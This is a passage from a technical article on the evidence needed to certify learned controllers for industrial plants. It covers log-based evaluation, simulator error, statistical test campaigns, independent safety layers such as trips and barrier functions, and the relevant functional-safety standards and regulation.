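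Dann and colleagues propose fitting the simulator with two programs. One searches for the controller whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the search depends on comparisons with the real system, so engineers might have to collect data from the plant under the conditions where they trust the simulator least.

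It is also hard to show that e is small enough. Suppose the plant does what the simulator predicts in all 438 raised-setpoint hours of a year's log. By the same binomial calculation as for matching shifts, the chance of an outcome that the simulator leaves out could still be 0.7% per raised-setpoint hour, seven times the violation probability allowed for a whole shift. Only engineering knowledge, such as an analysis of what can go wrong with each pump and valve, can support a smaller figure.

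Total variation can also be too strict. If the simulator predicts exactly 24.1°C and the plant always reaches exactly 24.2°C, the two distributions do not overlap and e is 1, although the error may be harmless. Dann and colleagues suggest that distances that account for how far apart the predictions are, such as the Wasserstein distance, often suit continuous measurements better. For safety, an error of 0.1°C matters only if the temperature comes within 0.1°C of the limit, so turning the simulator's error into a margin in degrees may be more useful.

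Zhang and colleagues use a bound that depends on the largest total variation distance over all states and actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, the bound is wider than the whole range of possible scores unless that distance is below about 0.005. They argue that physical laws reduce the distance, which is plausible if the laws are right for the plant. But the average percentage errors they report can't establish how small the largest distance is.

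### Random test campaigns

Estimating the violation probability within a simulator is much easier. The engineers draw the weather, heat load and faults for each shift at random, run the candidate controller and count the violations. By the same binomial calculation used for matching shifts, 299 simulated shifts without a violation support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the simulated probability is below 1%, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 requires 2,995 shifts without a violation. At one second per simulated shift, that takes about 50 minutes, whereas the log-based test needed about 70 years of records.

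The calculation requires independent random draws from the conditions named in the safety claim, so it doesn't apply to 299 scenarios that an engineer picked, however difficult they are. As with logs, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, but engineers can easily simulate new shifts and repeat the final test at a stricter confidence level.

Random campaigns are inefficient for rare faults. If a pump fails in one shift out of 1,000, a campaign of 299 shifts has only a 26% chance of including a failure. Engineers can instead run a separate campaign in which the pump fails in every shift. If none of those 299 shifts has a violation, the probability of a violation when the pump fails is below 1%, so pump failures contribute less than one violation in 100,000 shifts. This is one of the best arguments for simulators, because a plant's log may contain no pump failures. The failure rate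 itself still has to come from maintenance records or the manufacturer.

The simulator's error has to be added to the campaign's result. If the simulated probability of a violation is below 1% and the simulator is wrong by at most 0.6 percentage points, the true probability is below 1.6%. A million simulated shifts without a violation would reduce the 1% almost to zero but leave the 0.6 points unchanged. After a few thousand shifts, improving the simulator is therefore usually more useful than running it for longer.

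Some methods also use the simulation campaign to decide where the candidate may operate. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a method that alternates between training a robot controller and testing it statistically in simulation, gradually enlarging the region of operation in which it passes. The method produces both a controller and a region where the tests support its safety. For the cooling loop, the region might be a range of heat loads and outdoor temperatures, and the existing controller would take over outside that range.

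### Searching for the boundary of safe operation

Many runs in a random campaign test conditions where the candidate is obviously safe. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) concentrates its simulated runs near the boundary between success and failure, then uses the results to deploy a learned controller, refuse it or abstain. The method starts from a "deployment contract" that specifies the operating conditions (70% normal and 30% stressed in its tests), the largest acceptable probability of failure (5%), an error rate for the decision (10%) and a conventional controller to use when the method abstains.

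Each simulated run starts with a score of 1 and loses points for violations, bad results in the worst cases and slow recovery. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. A controller can therefore break a limit briefly in every run and still count as safe, so this standard is weaker than the violation probability used for the cooling loop.

The method finds the boundary by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score in untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. For each new test, the method favours conditions that are likely under the contract and have a predicted score close to 0.8 and a large uncertainty. The search took 152 runs per controller, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest. A neural network then converts a summary of the search into a predicted risk, between 0 and 1, that the controller is unsafe.

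The predicted risk could be wrong, so the method corrects it by conformal calibration, a technique that uses past errors to set a margin. Jang and colleagues trained about 500 other controllers and tested each in new simulated scenarios, labelling it unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of them. For an unsafe controller, the shortfall is 1 minus the predicted risk. For a safe one, it is zero. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 shortfalls, so about nine controllers in ten had a shortfall no larger than q. The decision for a new candidate is then:

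- deploy if predicted risk + q ≤ 5%
- refuse if predicted risk > 5%
- abstain otherwise

An unsafe candidate can pass only if its predicted risk is at most 0.05, which means its shortfall is at least 0.95. The rule can deploy a controller only if q is also at most 0.05, so an unsafe candidate that passes has a shortfall far above q. If the candidate comes from the same source as the calibration controllers, the probability that its shortfall exceeds q is at most 10%.

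Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a company's digital twin of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 21 standard disturbances. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. It decided to deploy or refuse 88.6% of candidates on average and abstained on the rest. In a separate comparison, with each method adjusted to decide on 85% of candidates, 4.8% of the controllers DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for an existing boundary-search method. Removing the option to abstain raised DEPLOY-RL's share of unsafe deployments to 16.4%.

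The theorem limits the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and deployed to 10%. It does not guarantee the 4.4%, which is the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe. If the method deployed only 20 of every 100 candidates, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. If only 8% of candidates were unsafe, the method could deploy all of them and stay within the limit. As with Thomas's tests on logs, the probability that an approved controller is safe depends partly on the quality of the candidates.

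The theorem also assumes that the candidate and the calibration controllers are exchangeable, meaning that nothing about how they were produced distinguishes one from the others. Jang and colleagues approximated this by training about 500 controllers, using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. Few plant operators would want to train that many just for calibration. A company would be more likely to develop one controller for months and submit the best version, and the paper lists this kind of selection as a violation of the assumption.

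Abstaining is not always safe either. The fallback in the tests was model predictive control with tighter limits than the basic version. The basic version had an unsafe rate of 11.2% and conventional PID control had one of 22.3%, judged by the same standard as the learned controllers. The fallback may have been safer because of its tighter limits, but a safety case would need evidence for the fallback as well as the candidate.

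All the labels come from simulation, so even a perfect result would show only that the method predicts which controllers fail in the simulator. For papermaking, Jang and colleagues checked the twin against production data it had not seen, comparing the spread of each measurement, how measurements varied over time and how the process responded to sudden changes. They describe their guarantees as relative to the simulator, and recommend further checks and a period in which the controller runs without control of the plant. The method also becomes less reliable when actual conditions differ from the contract. With a 30% difference, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it only to 9.2%.

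### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

Engineers can measure a simulator's errors against the real system and require the controller to cope with them, rather than assume the simulator is accurate. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this with two kinds of robot in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, using a very simple model of how each one moves.

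Akella and colleagues sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its position and heading one time step later with the model's prediction. They did this 600 times with the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and used the largest difference as the margin. By the same formula as for the 299 clean shifts, 600 samples give 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of further differences, sampled in the same way, will be no larger than the margin. For a four-legged robot they took 100 samples, which lowers the 99.5% to 97%.

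Next, they added a random disturbance, up to the size of the margin, to every step of the model. They looked for a controller that avoided obstacles in this noisier simulation with a probability of at least 99%, again at 95% confidence. They then ran the chosen controllers on the real robots. All 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one succeeded. This is better evidence than a simulated test, because the prediction could have proved wrong on real hardware. On their own, however, 40 and 10 successful runs show only that the failure probabilities are below about 7% and 26%.

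The guarantee covers a single step. If each hourly step of the cooling loop had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the margin, the chance of exceeding it at some point in a six-hour shift could be about 3%. Reducing the chance per shift to one in 1,000 would take about 18,000 hourly samples, or two years of experiments. The samples would also have to represent the states that the candidate visits. Random commands are an acceptable way to collect samples from a small laboratory robot, but on a plant some samples would have to start close to the temperature limit, where operators are least willing to experiment.

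Random disturbances can also understate the effect of a consistent error. Suppose the simulator predicts a temperature 0.5°C too low every hour and the errors accumulate, so its prediction is 3°C too low after six hours. Random disturbances between −0.5°C and +0.5°C largely cancel out, and typically add up to only about 0.7°C over the same period. Engineers could instead hold the disturbance at its worst value throughout the shift, which is safer but might rule out some acceptable controllers.

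A single margin is also larger than necessary in most conditions if the simulator is inaccurate in only a few. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) fits a neural network that gives a different gap for different conditions. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to systems that can respond differently to the same command. However, both papers use a more detailed simulator in place of the real system.

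In the 2026 paper, the researchers sampled a grid of states for a small wheeled robot, tried every permitted command in each, and repeated each test 1,000 times in the detailed simulator. They measured the gap between the average result and a simple model's prediction, and assumed a limit on how quickly that gap could change between grid points. The new controller hit no obstacles in simulation, while an earlier one, designed with a gap that ignored randomness, had hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs.

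Their formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. It is that, with a probability of about 96%, the robot's *average* path reaches the target without hitting an obstacle. Individual runs can still be unsafe. The 1,000 clean runs are direct evidence about individual runs, but they all started from the same position.

Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. Their sampling method would be very difficult to use on a real plant. On the cooling loop, 1,000 repeats of a single state and setpoint would take at least 42 days, and nobody could return the equipment, the weather and the heat load to the same state before each repeat.

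## The case for relying on independent protection

Logs and simulators are both used to predict how a candidate controller will affect the plant, and both need an enormous amount of evidence when violations are rare. Independent protection is meant to make that prediction unnecessary. If separate equipment keeps the plant safe whatever the controller does, the safety claim can be based on that equipment, whether or not the controller was learned.

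On the cooling loop, the independent protection is the high-temperature switch, which only compares the temperature with a limit. Engineers can list the ways it might fail, such as a drifting sensor or contacts that stick together, and test it in minutes by warming the sensor. The result remains valid when the developers retrain the controller, whereas a test on logs or in a simulator applies only to the version they tested. The switch also covers faults nobody thought to simulate, as long as they raise the temperature.

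### Layers of protection

Engineers call this discipline functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and process plants use a companion standard, IEC 61511. Under both, engineers start with a hazard, estimate how often it would cause harm without protection, decide what rate is tolerable, and add protection until the expected rate is low enough. They normally keep the protection separate from the control system because the protection has to cover controller faults too.

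Each independent layer of protection receives a credit, which is the factor by which it reduces the frequency of the hazard. Suppose faults in the cooling loop push the temperature up to an alarm once a year. An operator deals with nine alarms in ten, which leaves 0.1 demands a year on the switch. The switch fails once in 100 demands, so the number of times a year that the equipment overheats is

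1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Multiplying the credits is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the controller, the alarm and the switch all read the same temperature sensor, one stuck sensor disables all three. Shared software can cause a similar problem. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, warn that attackers could manipulate an AI system to bypass safety measures. Attackers can't do this to a switch that isn't connected to the network.

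The figure of one failure in 100 demands depends on maintenance. Suppose the switch develops a hidden fault with probability 0.02 a year and a technician tests it annually. A fault then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the switch is out of action about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5). Testing twice a year would halve that. Such testing is ordinary maintenance and is much easier than predicting the behaviour of a neural network.

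### How the controller affects the demand rate

The switch prevents 99 out of 100 accidents, but how many still happen depends on how often the switch has to act. If the learned controller raises this demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year, the equipment will overheat 0.01 times a year instead of 0.001, even though the switch is as reliable as before.

A tenfold increase is plausible. If the existing controller holds the equipment at 24°C and the switch acts at 30°C, it takes a disturbance of at least 6°C to cause a demand. A candidate trained to save energy might, while working as intended, hold the equipment at 28°C, where a disturbance of 2°C is enough. Small disturbances are usually much more common than large ones.

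A learned controller can also weaken the other layers. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If the operator deals with only half the alarms, demands on the switch rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, even if the number of alarms stays the same.

A second switch can compensate for the higher demand rate. If it failed independently of the first, both would fail only once in 10,000 demands. In practice, a single cause can disable both, as when a technician calibrates them with the same faulty instrument. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the pair fails about once in 900 demands. At one demand a year, that brings the overheating rate back to about 0.001 a year. But the engineers would need to have estimated the new demand rate to know that they needed a second switch.

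Estimating the demand rate is much easier than estimating the accident rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the equipment overheats less than once per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without an accident. Showing that the demand rate is less than one per 10 years takes about 30 years without a demand, which 30 similar loops could supply in a single year. If the switch really fails only once in 100 demands, it reduces the evidence needed about the controller by a factor of 100, but the controller's behaviour still matters, contrary to the original claim.

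### Learned controllers in the safety standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also recognise the demand-rate problem. Their technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, has an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at Level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At Level D, the AI is separated and its behaviour controlled well enough to prevent any effect.

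A learned controller with a reliable trip behind it might seem to belong at Level D. If it can change the demand rate, though, it belongs at Level C, where the technology inside the controller matters. TR 5469 uses three classes for this:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist.
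- Class III is technology for which no known methods are sufficient.

Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. At Level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. At Level C, the report has no solution for Class III. It also allows learning only during development at this level, so the controller that Luo and colleagues retrained every day on live buildings would not qualify.

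TR 5469 is only guidance, but ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, that will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the German standards body's website, lists the first part as a project whose scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

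The next edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this work. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard will apply to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440, but not to Class III software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force, so a company that wants to put a neural network inside the protection has little guidance. Putting the network in the controller and keeping the protection conventional is much easier to justify.

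### Limits, trips and fallback controllers

The simplest form of protection is a fixed limit on what the controller can command. Suppose the building's management system rejects any water temperature above 18°C. By the energy balance used for the simulator, the equipment settles at the water temperature plus Q/K, the heat load divided by the heat-transfer coefficient. If Q/K is 8°C, the equipment settles at 26°C, below its limit of 30°C. But if dirt in the heat exchanger reduces K by 40%, Q/K rises to 13.3°C and the equipment reaches 31.3°C, even though the controller never exceeded the water limit. To allow for the dirt, the engineers would have to lower the water limit to 16.7°C and give up some of the energy saving even when the exchanger was clean. TR 5469 similarly warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just imitates the limiter.

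A hard-wired trip responds directly to the equipment's temperature, so it doesn't matter whether dirt, a failed pump or a bad setpoint caused the overheating. But each trip stops production, so frequent trips are expensive and give staff a reason to raise the trip point or bypass the switch.

A monitor with a fallback controller can intervene earlier. When a measurement or a proposed action looks unsafe, the monitor hands control to a simpler program, often the one that ran the plant before. It has to do this while the fallback can still prevent a violation. Suppose the temperature can rise by 0.5°C a minute, the monitor checks every five minutes, and colder water takes six minutes to have an effect. The temperature could rise by 5.5°C before the fallback stopped it, so the monitor has to hand over at 24.5°C to keep the temperature from exceeding 30°C. A candidate that saves energy by running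 at 28°C would lose control before reaching that temperature. Checking every ten seconds would raise the handover point to about 27°C.

It is also difficult to detect when a learned controller is outside the conditions it was trained for. TR 5469 points out that simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. The heat load, the outdoor temperature and the number of running pumps may each be within last year's range, even if the log contains no hot day with a full load and a pump out of service. A second learned model could look for unfamiliar combinations, but the engineers would then need to justify treating it as independent of the controller.

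A more sophisticated approach is to calculate which actions would keep the plant in a safe region. For the cooling loop, the protection could accept a water temperature T_water only if

T + (Δt / C) × [Q_max − K_min × (T − T_water)] ≤ T_safe

The left side is the same energy balance, with Δt now the time until the next decision. Q_max is the largest heat load and K_min the poorest heat transfer that the engineers consider possible. They choose T_safe so that if the equipment starts at or below T_safe, the coldest available water can keep it from exceeding T_safe. Control theorists call such methods barrier functions. The method requires much less than a full simulator because the engineers need only worst-case values, not the probability of each outcome. But if the real heat load exceeds Q_max, the guarantee no longer applies.

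### Filters that correct actions

A filter changes an unsuitable action instead of rejecting it. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) tested one on a simulated polymer reactor. The reaction releases heat and can run away at about 365 K, only 10 K above the highest target temperature.

The researchers simulated 100 runs under conventional controllers in each of three scenarios, and trained learned controllers on the records. They also fitted a neural network that predicts a cost from the reactor's state and the proposed action. The cost is the error in polymer concentration plus the error in temperature. At each step, the filter calculates how the predicted cost would change if the action changed slightly, then moves the action in the direction that reduces it:

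corrected action = proposed action − η × slope of the predicted cost

where η sets the size of the correction.

With an ordinary neural network, the predicted cost can have several dips, and following the slope may lead to one that isn't the lowest. Durkin and colleagues used an input convex network, whose structure forces the predicted cost to be bowl-shaped with respect to the action. Any dip is then the lowest point, and a small enough correction always reduces the predicted cost unless it is already at its minimum. This mathematical guarantee covers only the predicted cost. Whether the correction makes the reactor safer depends on whether the network's predictions are right, which the researchers could test only in simulation.

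The convex shape made the predictions less accurate. In one scenario, the convex network explained 73% of the variation in cost, compared with 99% for an ordinary network, yet its corrections worked better. The two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant temperature. Durkin and colleagues could test which changes worked better by running both networks in the simulator, but an engineer with only a plant's log would have no way to do this.

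The tests also measured performance more than safety. On a scale where the worst conventional run scores 0 and the best scores 100, the filter raised the average score of a controller that imitated the records from 4.7 to 66.9 in one scenario, but raised a stronger controller's average only from 88.4 to 88.9. During startup, the stronger controller's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1, which may matter more for safety. However, the performance measure penalizes a temperature 5 K too low as much as one 5 K too high, although only the higher temperature brings a runaway closer. Durkin and colleagues also had to tune η, because too large a correction could cause overshoot and instability.

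They report that the filtered imitator stayed within safe bounds throughout all 100 runs in one scenario. But the target temperature falls in that scenario, and they say the risk of a runaway was in the other two. Even 100 runs without a violation in the most dangerous scenario would show only that the probability of a violation was below about 3%.

The filter is not independent of the controller either, because the researchers trained both on the same records. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous action in one shift out of 100, and a filter misses one dangerous action in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 shifts. But if half of the dangerous proposals come from a gap in the log, and the filter misses all of those because of the same gap, one gets through about every 200 shifts. A safety case should therefore give a learned filter much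 less credit than a switch set from the manufacturer's temperature rating.

### Official guidance and EU law

In December 2025, nine national agencies, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise companies to begin on infrastructure built for testing, then use more realistic non-production systems with real control hardware, and move to production only after enough testing. They say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for doing so. The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

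The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to choose the thresholds. Some of its advice also conflicts in practice. Manual control is a weak fallback if staff have lost the skills for it, as the agencies worry they might, and a person who approves a setpoint every five minutes may soon stop checking carefully. TR 5469 notes that human supervision can even add risk, for example when a driver takes over from a cautious automated car because they haven't noticed the ice on the road.

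EU law will be binding, but it may not cover many of these controllers. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A learned controller that sets temperatures in a district heating network could meet the definition but not the narrower description. The owner could also argue that independent protection prevents the controller's failure from endangering anyone. A chemical plant's cooling loop is not on the list, though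 separate rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery may apply.

High-risk systems will need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

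### Hazards that the protection does not cover

Protection works only against hazards that someone has identified. The high-temperature switch does nothing if a controller makes the water so cold that moisture condenses on electrical equipment, because the temperature is well below the limit. Every setpoint may also be within its permitted range. A hazard can also come from a combination of permitted actions, as with the pairs of purity targets in Rosenthal's distillation column. A humidity sensor would deal with the condensation, but an engineer would have to think of that hazard before adding one. A learned controller is more likely than the old rules to find combinations that nobody has tried.

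Slow damage is also difficult to catch. Suppose a chiller's compressor can survive 40,000 starts. At four starts a day it lasts about 27 years, but a controller that starts it 24 times a day wears it out in less than five. Each start is harmless, so no trip acts, and a trial of a few months would probably look successful. Compressor failures may later become more frequent, which would increase demands on the switch. A limit on daily starts would prevent this, but engineers would need a similar limit for every form of wear that the controller could accelerate.

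The argument is weakest for plants that can't quickly be put into a safe state. Cutting power makes the cooling loop safe because the equipment stops producing heat. But in a reactor like the one Durkin and colleagues simulated, the reaction can keep producing heat after the feed stops, so switching everything off, including the cooling, could make matters worse. In a hospital or on a power grid, the shutdown itself may harm people. The protection must then keep the plant running safely, so it needs a fallback controller, not just a switch.

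Such a fallback may have years of good records, but they come from conditions it created. If it always kept the equipment near 24°C, its log provides very little evidence of whether it could recover from 28°C with a dirty heat exchanger, and the learned controller might leave the equipment in that state.

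## Do the records cover what the new controller will do?

Every log has the same limitation as the fallback's log, because the controller that was running determined which conditions appear in it. Coverage depends on how many of the situations the new controller would face and the actions it would take fall within those conditions.

The three positions differ mainly in how they deal with gaps in the records. Log-based methods can evaluate only new controllers that stay close to what the existing controller did, simulators model other behavior with equations that may be wrong, and independent protection is meant to avoid relying on logs or simulators.

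### When the existing controller never varies its choices

Unlike the existing controller in the cooling example, most industrial controllers follow a fixed rule, such as raising the setpoint whenever the outdoor air is below 5°C.

If the candidate disagrees with such a controller even once in a shift, that shift's importance weight is zero. Bloor and colleagues point out that self-normalised and doubly robust estimators reduce variance but don't solve this problem. They doubt that off-policy evaluation is ready for process plants, but they think it deserves more research because trying out an untested controller is expensive.

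Zero weights can make a dangerous candidate look safe. If every recorded shift includes an action the candidate would never take, the importance sampling estimate is zero, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes. An estimate of zero would count against the candidate if the score measured energy saved, but it looks perfect if the score counts violations. Checking the weights would reveal the problem, because their average would also be zero instead of 1. Fitted Q evaluation has no weights to check and would extrapolate without warning.

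Systems that rank items, such as search results, have the same difficulty. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators "fail drastically" when the old system always ranked by a fixed rule. One response is to borrow records from elsewhere, as *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) does. A company with 30 similar cooling loops might find that one ran with a raised setpoint for years and use its records for another. The borrowed records are useful only if the two loops respond the same way, which is doubtful if one has a dirtier heat exchanger.

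### How quickly the matching shifts run out

Even if the controller that produced the records varied its choices, coverage falls very quickly as the candidate departs from that controller. The table shows how often a recorded shift in the cooling example matches a candidate that raises the setpoint in certain hours and leaves it at "usual" in the others.

| Hours with a raised setpoint | Chance that a recorded shift matches | Average wait for a match |
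|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 11 hours |
| 1 | 3% | 8 days |
| 2 | 0.16% | 5 months |
| 3 | 1 in 11,000 | 7.5 years |
| 4 | 1 in 198,000 | 135 years |
| 5 | 1 in 3.6 million | 2,400 years |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 44,000 years |

Each additional hour in which the candidate raises the setpoint replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.05, so matches become 18 times rarer. The candidate that raises the setpoint once has about 43 matching shifts in a year's log. For the candidate that raises it in all six hours, the chance that a shift matches is 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million, which is an average of one match in about 44,000 years of logs. If the shift lasted twelve hours and the candidate raised the setpoint throughout, the chance would be about 1 in 4 quadrillion.

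However, the log contains 438 hours with a raised setpoint each year. Fitted Q evaluation learns from single hours and joins them together, so it needs records of hours with a raised setpoint that began in the states the candidate would reach, not a whole shift that matches the candidate's. The review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a controller requires coverage only along that controller's own path, which makes evaluation easier than finding the best controller.

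How much this helps depends on how long the plant's past keeps affecting it. If the equipment reaches its new temperature within an hour, the sixth raised hour in a row is much like the second, and a year's log contains about 22 raised hours that directly follow another. If the equipment takes six hours to warm up, the sixth raised hour begins in a state that the log probably doesn't contain.

Sensors may also miss an important part of the physical state. Suppose the concrete floor slowly absorbs heat and nobody measures its temperature. The log could then include hundreds of hours with a raised setpoint, all with a cool floor. For this reason, *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) treats coverage of actions and coverage of hidden physical states as separate conditions.

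### The certification exponent

*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) calculates the limit on what a better estimator can get out of the same log. It expresses this limit as the number of recorded episodes a developer needs, on average, to certify that a candidate scores better than the existing controller. The certificate must be sound, meaning that the chance of certifying a candidate that is not better is at most δ, whatever the plant is like.

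Suppose the real plant can safely run at a raised setpoint for six hours, and a second plant is identical except that six hours at the raised setpoint cause overheating half the time. The two plants' logs can differ only in shifts where the existing controller happened to raise the setpoint for six hours, which is one shift in 64 million. Any procedure that certified the candidate controller from a year of the safe plant's records would almost always certify it from a year of the dangerous plant's records too.

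Wang measures how hard it is to distinguish such plants by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount of evidence that one episode provides for one distribution over another. The certification exponent K* is the smallest divergence between the real log's distribution and that of any plant where the candidate is no better, with the existing controller's choice probabilities unchanged. Every sound procedure then satisfies

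expected number of episodes ≥ ln(1/δ) / K*

Importance sampling, per-decision weighting and doubly robust estimation all have the same minimum, K*, whatever regression they use. The choice of estimator affects only how close a developer gets to K*. Getting below K* requires new data or an assumption about the plant.

Wang also proves an upper limit on K* for cases where each episode gets a single score at the end and a score of zero is always possible:

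K* ≤ p × ln[(V_new − r) / (V_old − r)]

where p is the probability that the candidate could have produced the recorded actions, V_new and V_old are the two controllers' average scores, and r is the part of V_old that comes from matching episodes. For the cooling loop, let a shift score 1 if it has no violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the existing controller has a violation in one shift out of 1,000 and the candidate never has one. If the candidate raises the setpoint once per shift, certifying the improvement at 95% confidence takes at least 98,000 shifts on average, or 67 years. That is close to the 70 years from the binomial calculation, so a cleverer estimator would save very little. For the candidate that raises the setpoint all shift, the minimum is about 130 million years.

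Better statistical methods can still greatly reduce the data needed when coverage is reasonable. In most of Wang's tests, the new method took between 1.13 and 1.64 times the minimum number of episodes. On tasks that required memory, older bounds, including one of the kind Thomas uses, took 9 to 52 times as many episodes as the new method, or failed altogether.

For industrial controllers, the most important result is that a log cannot rule out the worst outcome for actions the existing controller never takes. The candidate can therefore be certified only if it still beats the existing controller when every such action gets the lowest possible score. Of 40 random test problems with unlogged actions, 26 were impossible to certify, although the candidate was better in 18 of those 26. For a cooling loop with a fixed-rule controller, every shift in which the candidate does something new would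 count as a violation. If the existing controller has one violation per 1,000 shifts, a candidate that departs from it in more than one shift per 1,000 could not pass, however long the log.

These results assume that developers know the probability with which the existing controller chose each action, which they rarely know when operators set the controls. The tests used small artificial problems, such as random decision trees and a puzzle about which of two doors hides a tiger. One update of the exact method took 210 seconds with 2,048 possible outcomes, and the cooling loop would have 729 million even with temperatures rounded into ten bands. Wang provides a faster version for larger problems. A certificate also shows only that the candidate is better than the existing controller, and the candidate may still not be safe enough.

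### Why simulators inherit the gap

A fitted simulator can predict the effect of six raised hours in a row, but its accuracy over the log is little evidence that the prediction is right. Suppose the equipment never goes above 25°C in the log, and it has internal fans that speed up at 26°C and add 30% to the heat load. An energy balance fitted to the log will match the data with almost no error if it assumes that the equipment always settles 8°C above the water temperature. For water at 20°C, the simulator will then predict 28°C, but the real equipment would reach 30.4°C, which is above the limit.

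Training would steer an energy-saving controller towards this mistake. If the simulator had erred the other way and predicted 32°C, the controller would have avoided warm water and wasted only some energy. *RENEW* (2026) describes exploiting favourable errors as the normal result of planning in a model outside its training data. Regressions that predict a controller's long-run score have the same weakness. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) explains that training repeatedly picks the action with the highest predicted score, even if no operator ever tried it, so overestimates feed into later predictions.

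*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one controller above another when the real system would reverse that order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when developers can choose among all small adjustments to a controller. Apart from trivial cases, a simulator that doesn't rank every controller exactly as the real system does must reverse at least one pair. That pair might not include the controller being considered for deployment, and the difference in scores may be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular controller is unsafe. But developers can't rule out the problem just by making the simulator more accurate. Under a more lenient definition of exploitability, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a length of time over which developers can rely on a simulator.

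Short planning horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares a learned model's predicted scores with the scores a controller achieved in swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. The differences were small over ten test runs for each of three training runs, probably because the controller planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A plant's engineers could make the same comparison, but only once the new controller was running on the plant.

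### What physics can justify

People who favour simulators can reasonably object that the figure of 64 million shifts assumes the plant might respond to six raised hours in any way at all, which real equipment cannot do. Suppose the energy balance shows that the equipment gets 63% of the way to its new temperature in one hour. It will then be 95% of the way there after three hours and over 99% after six. Three raised hours in a row are therefore nearly as informative as six, and the log should contain about one three-hour run a year.

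Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. They accept that limited data can't identify a single correct model, but argue that many methods respond with too much pessimism. They instead keep a range of plausible models and let the controller move beyond the data in a controlled way, aiming to stay consistent with the underlying physics.

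A correct assumption about the plant can greatly reduce the data needed. In one of Wang's tasks, the controller sees a cue, takes up to three irrelevant actions and then makes a choice. Assuming that the irrelevant actions had no effect reduced the minimum number of episodes by a factor of 2.4 with one such action, 6 with two and 13 with three. But when Wang ran the same method in an environment where the assumption was false, it wrongly certified the candidate every time.

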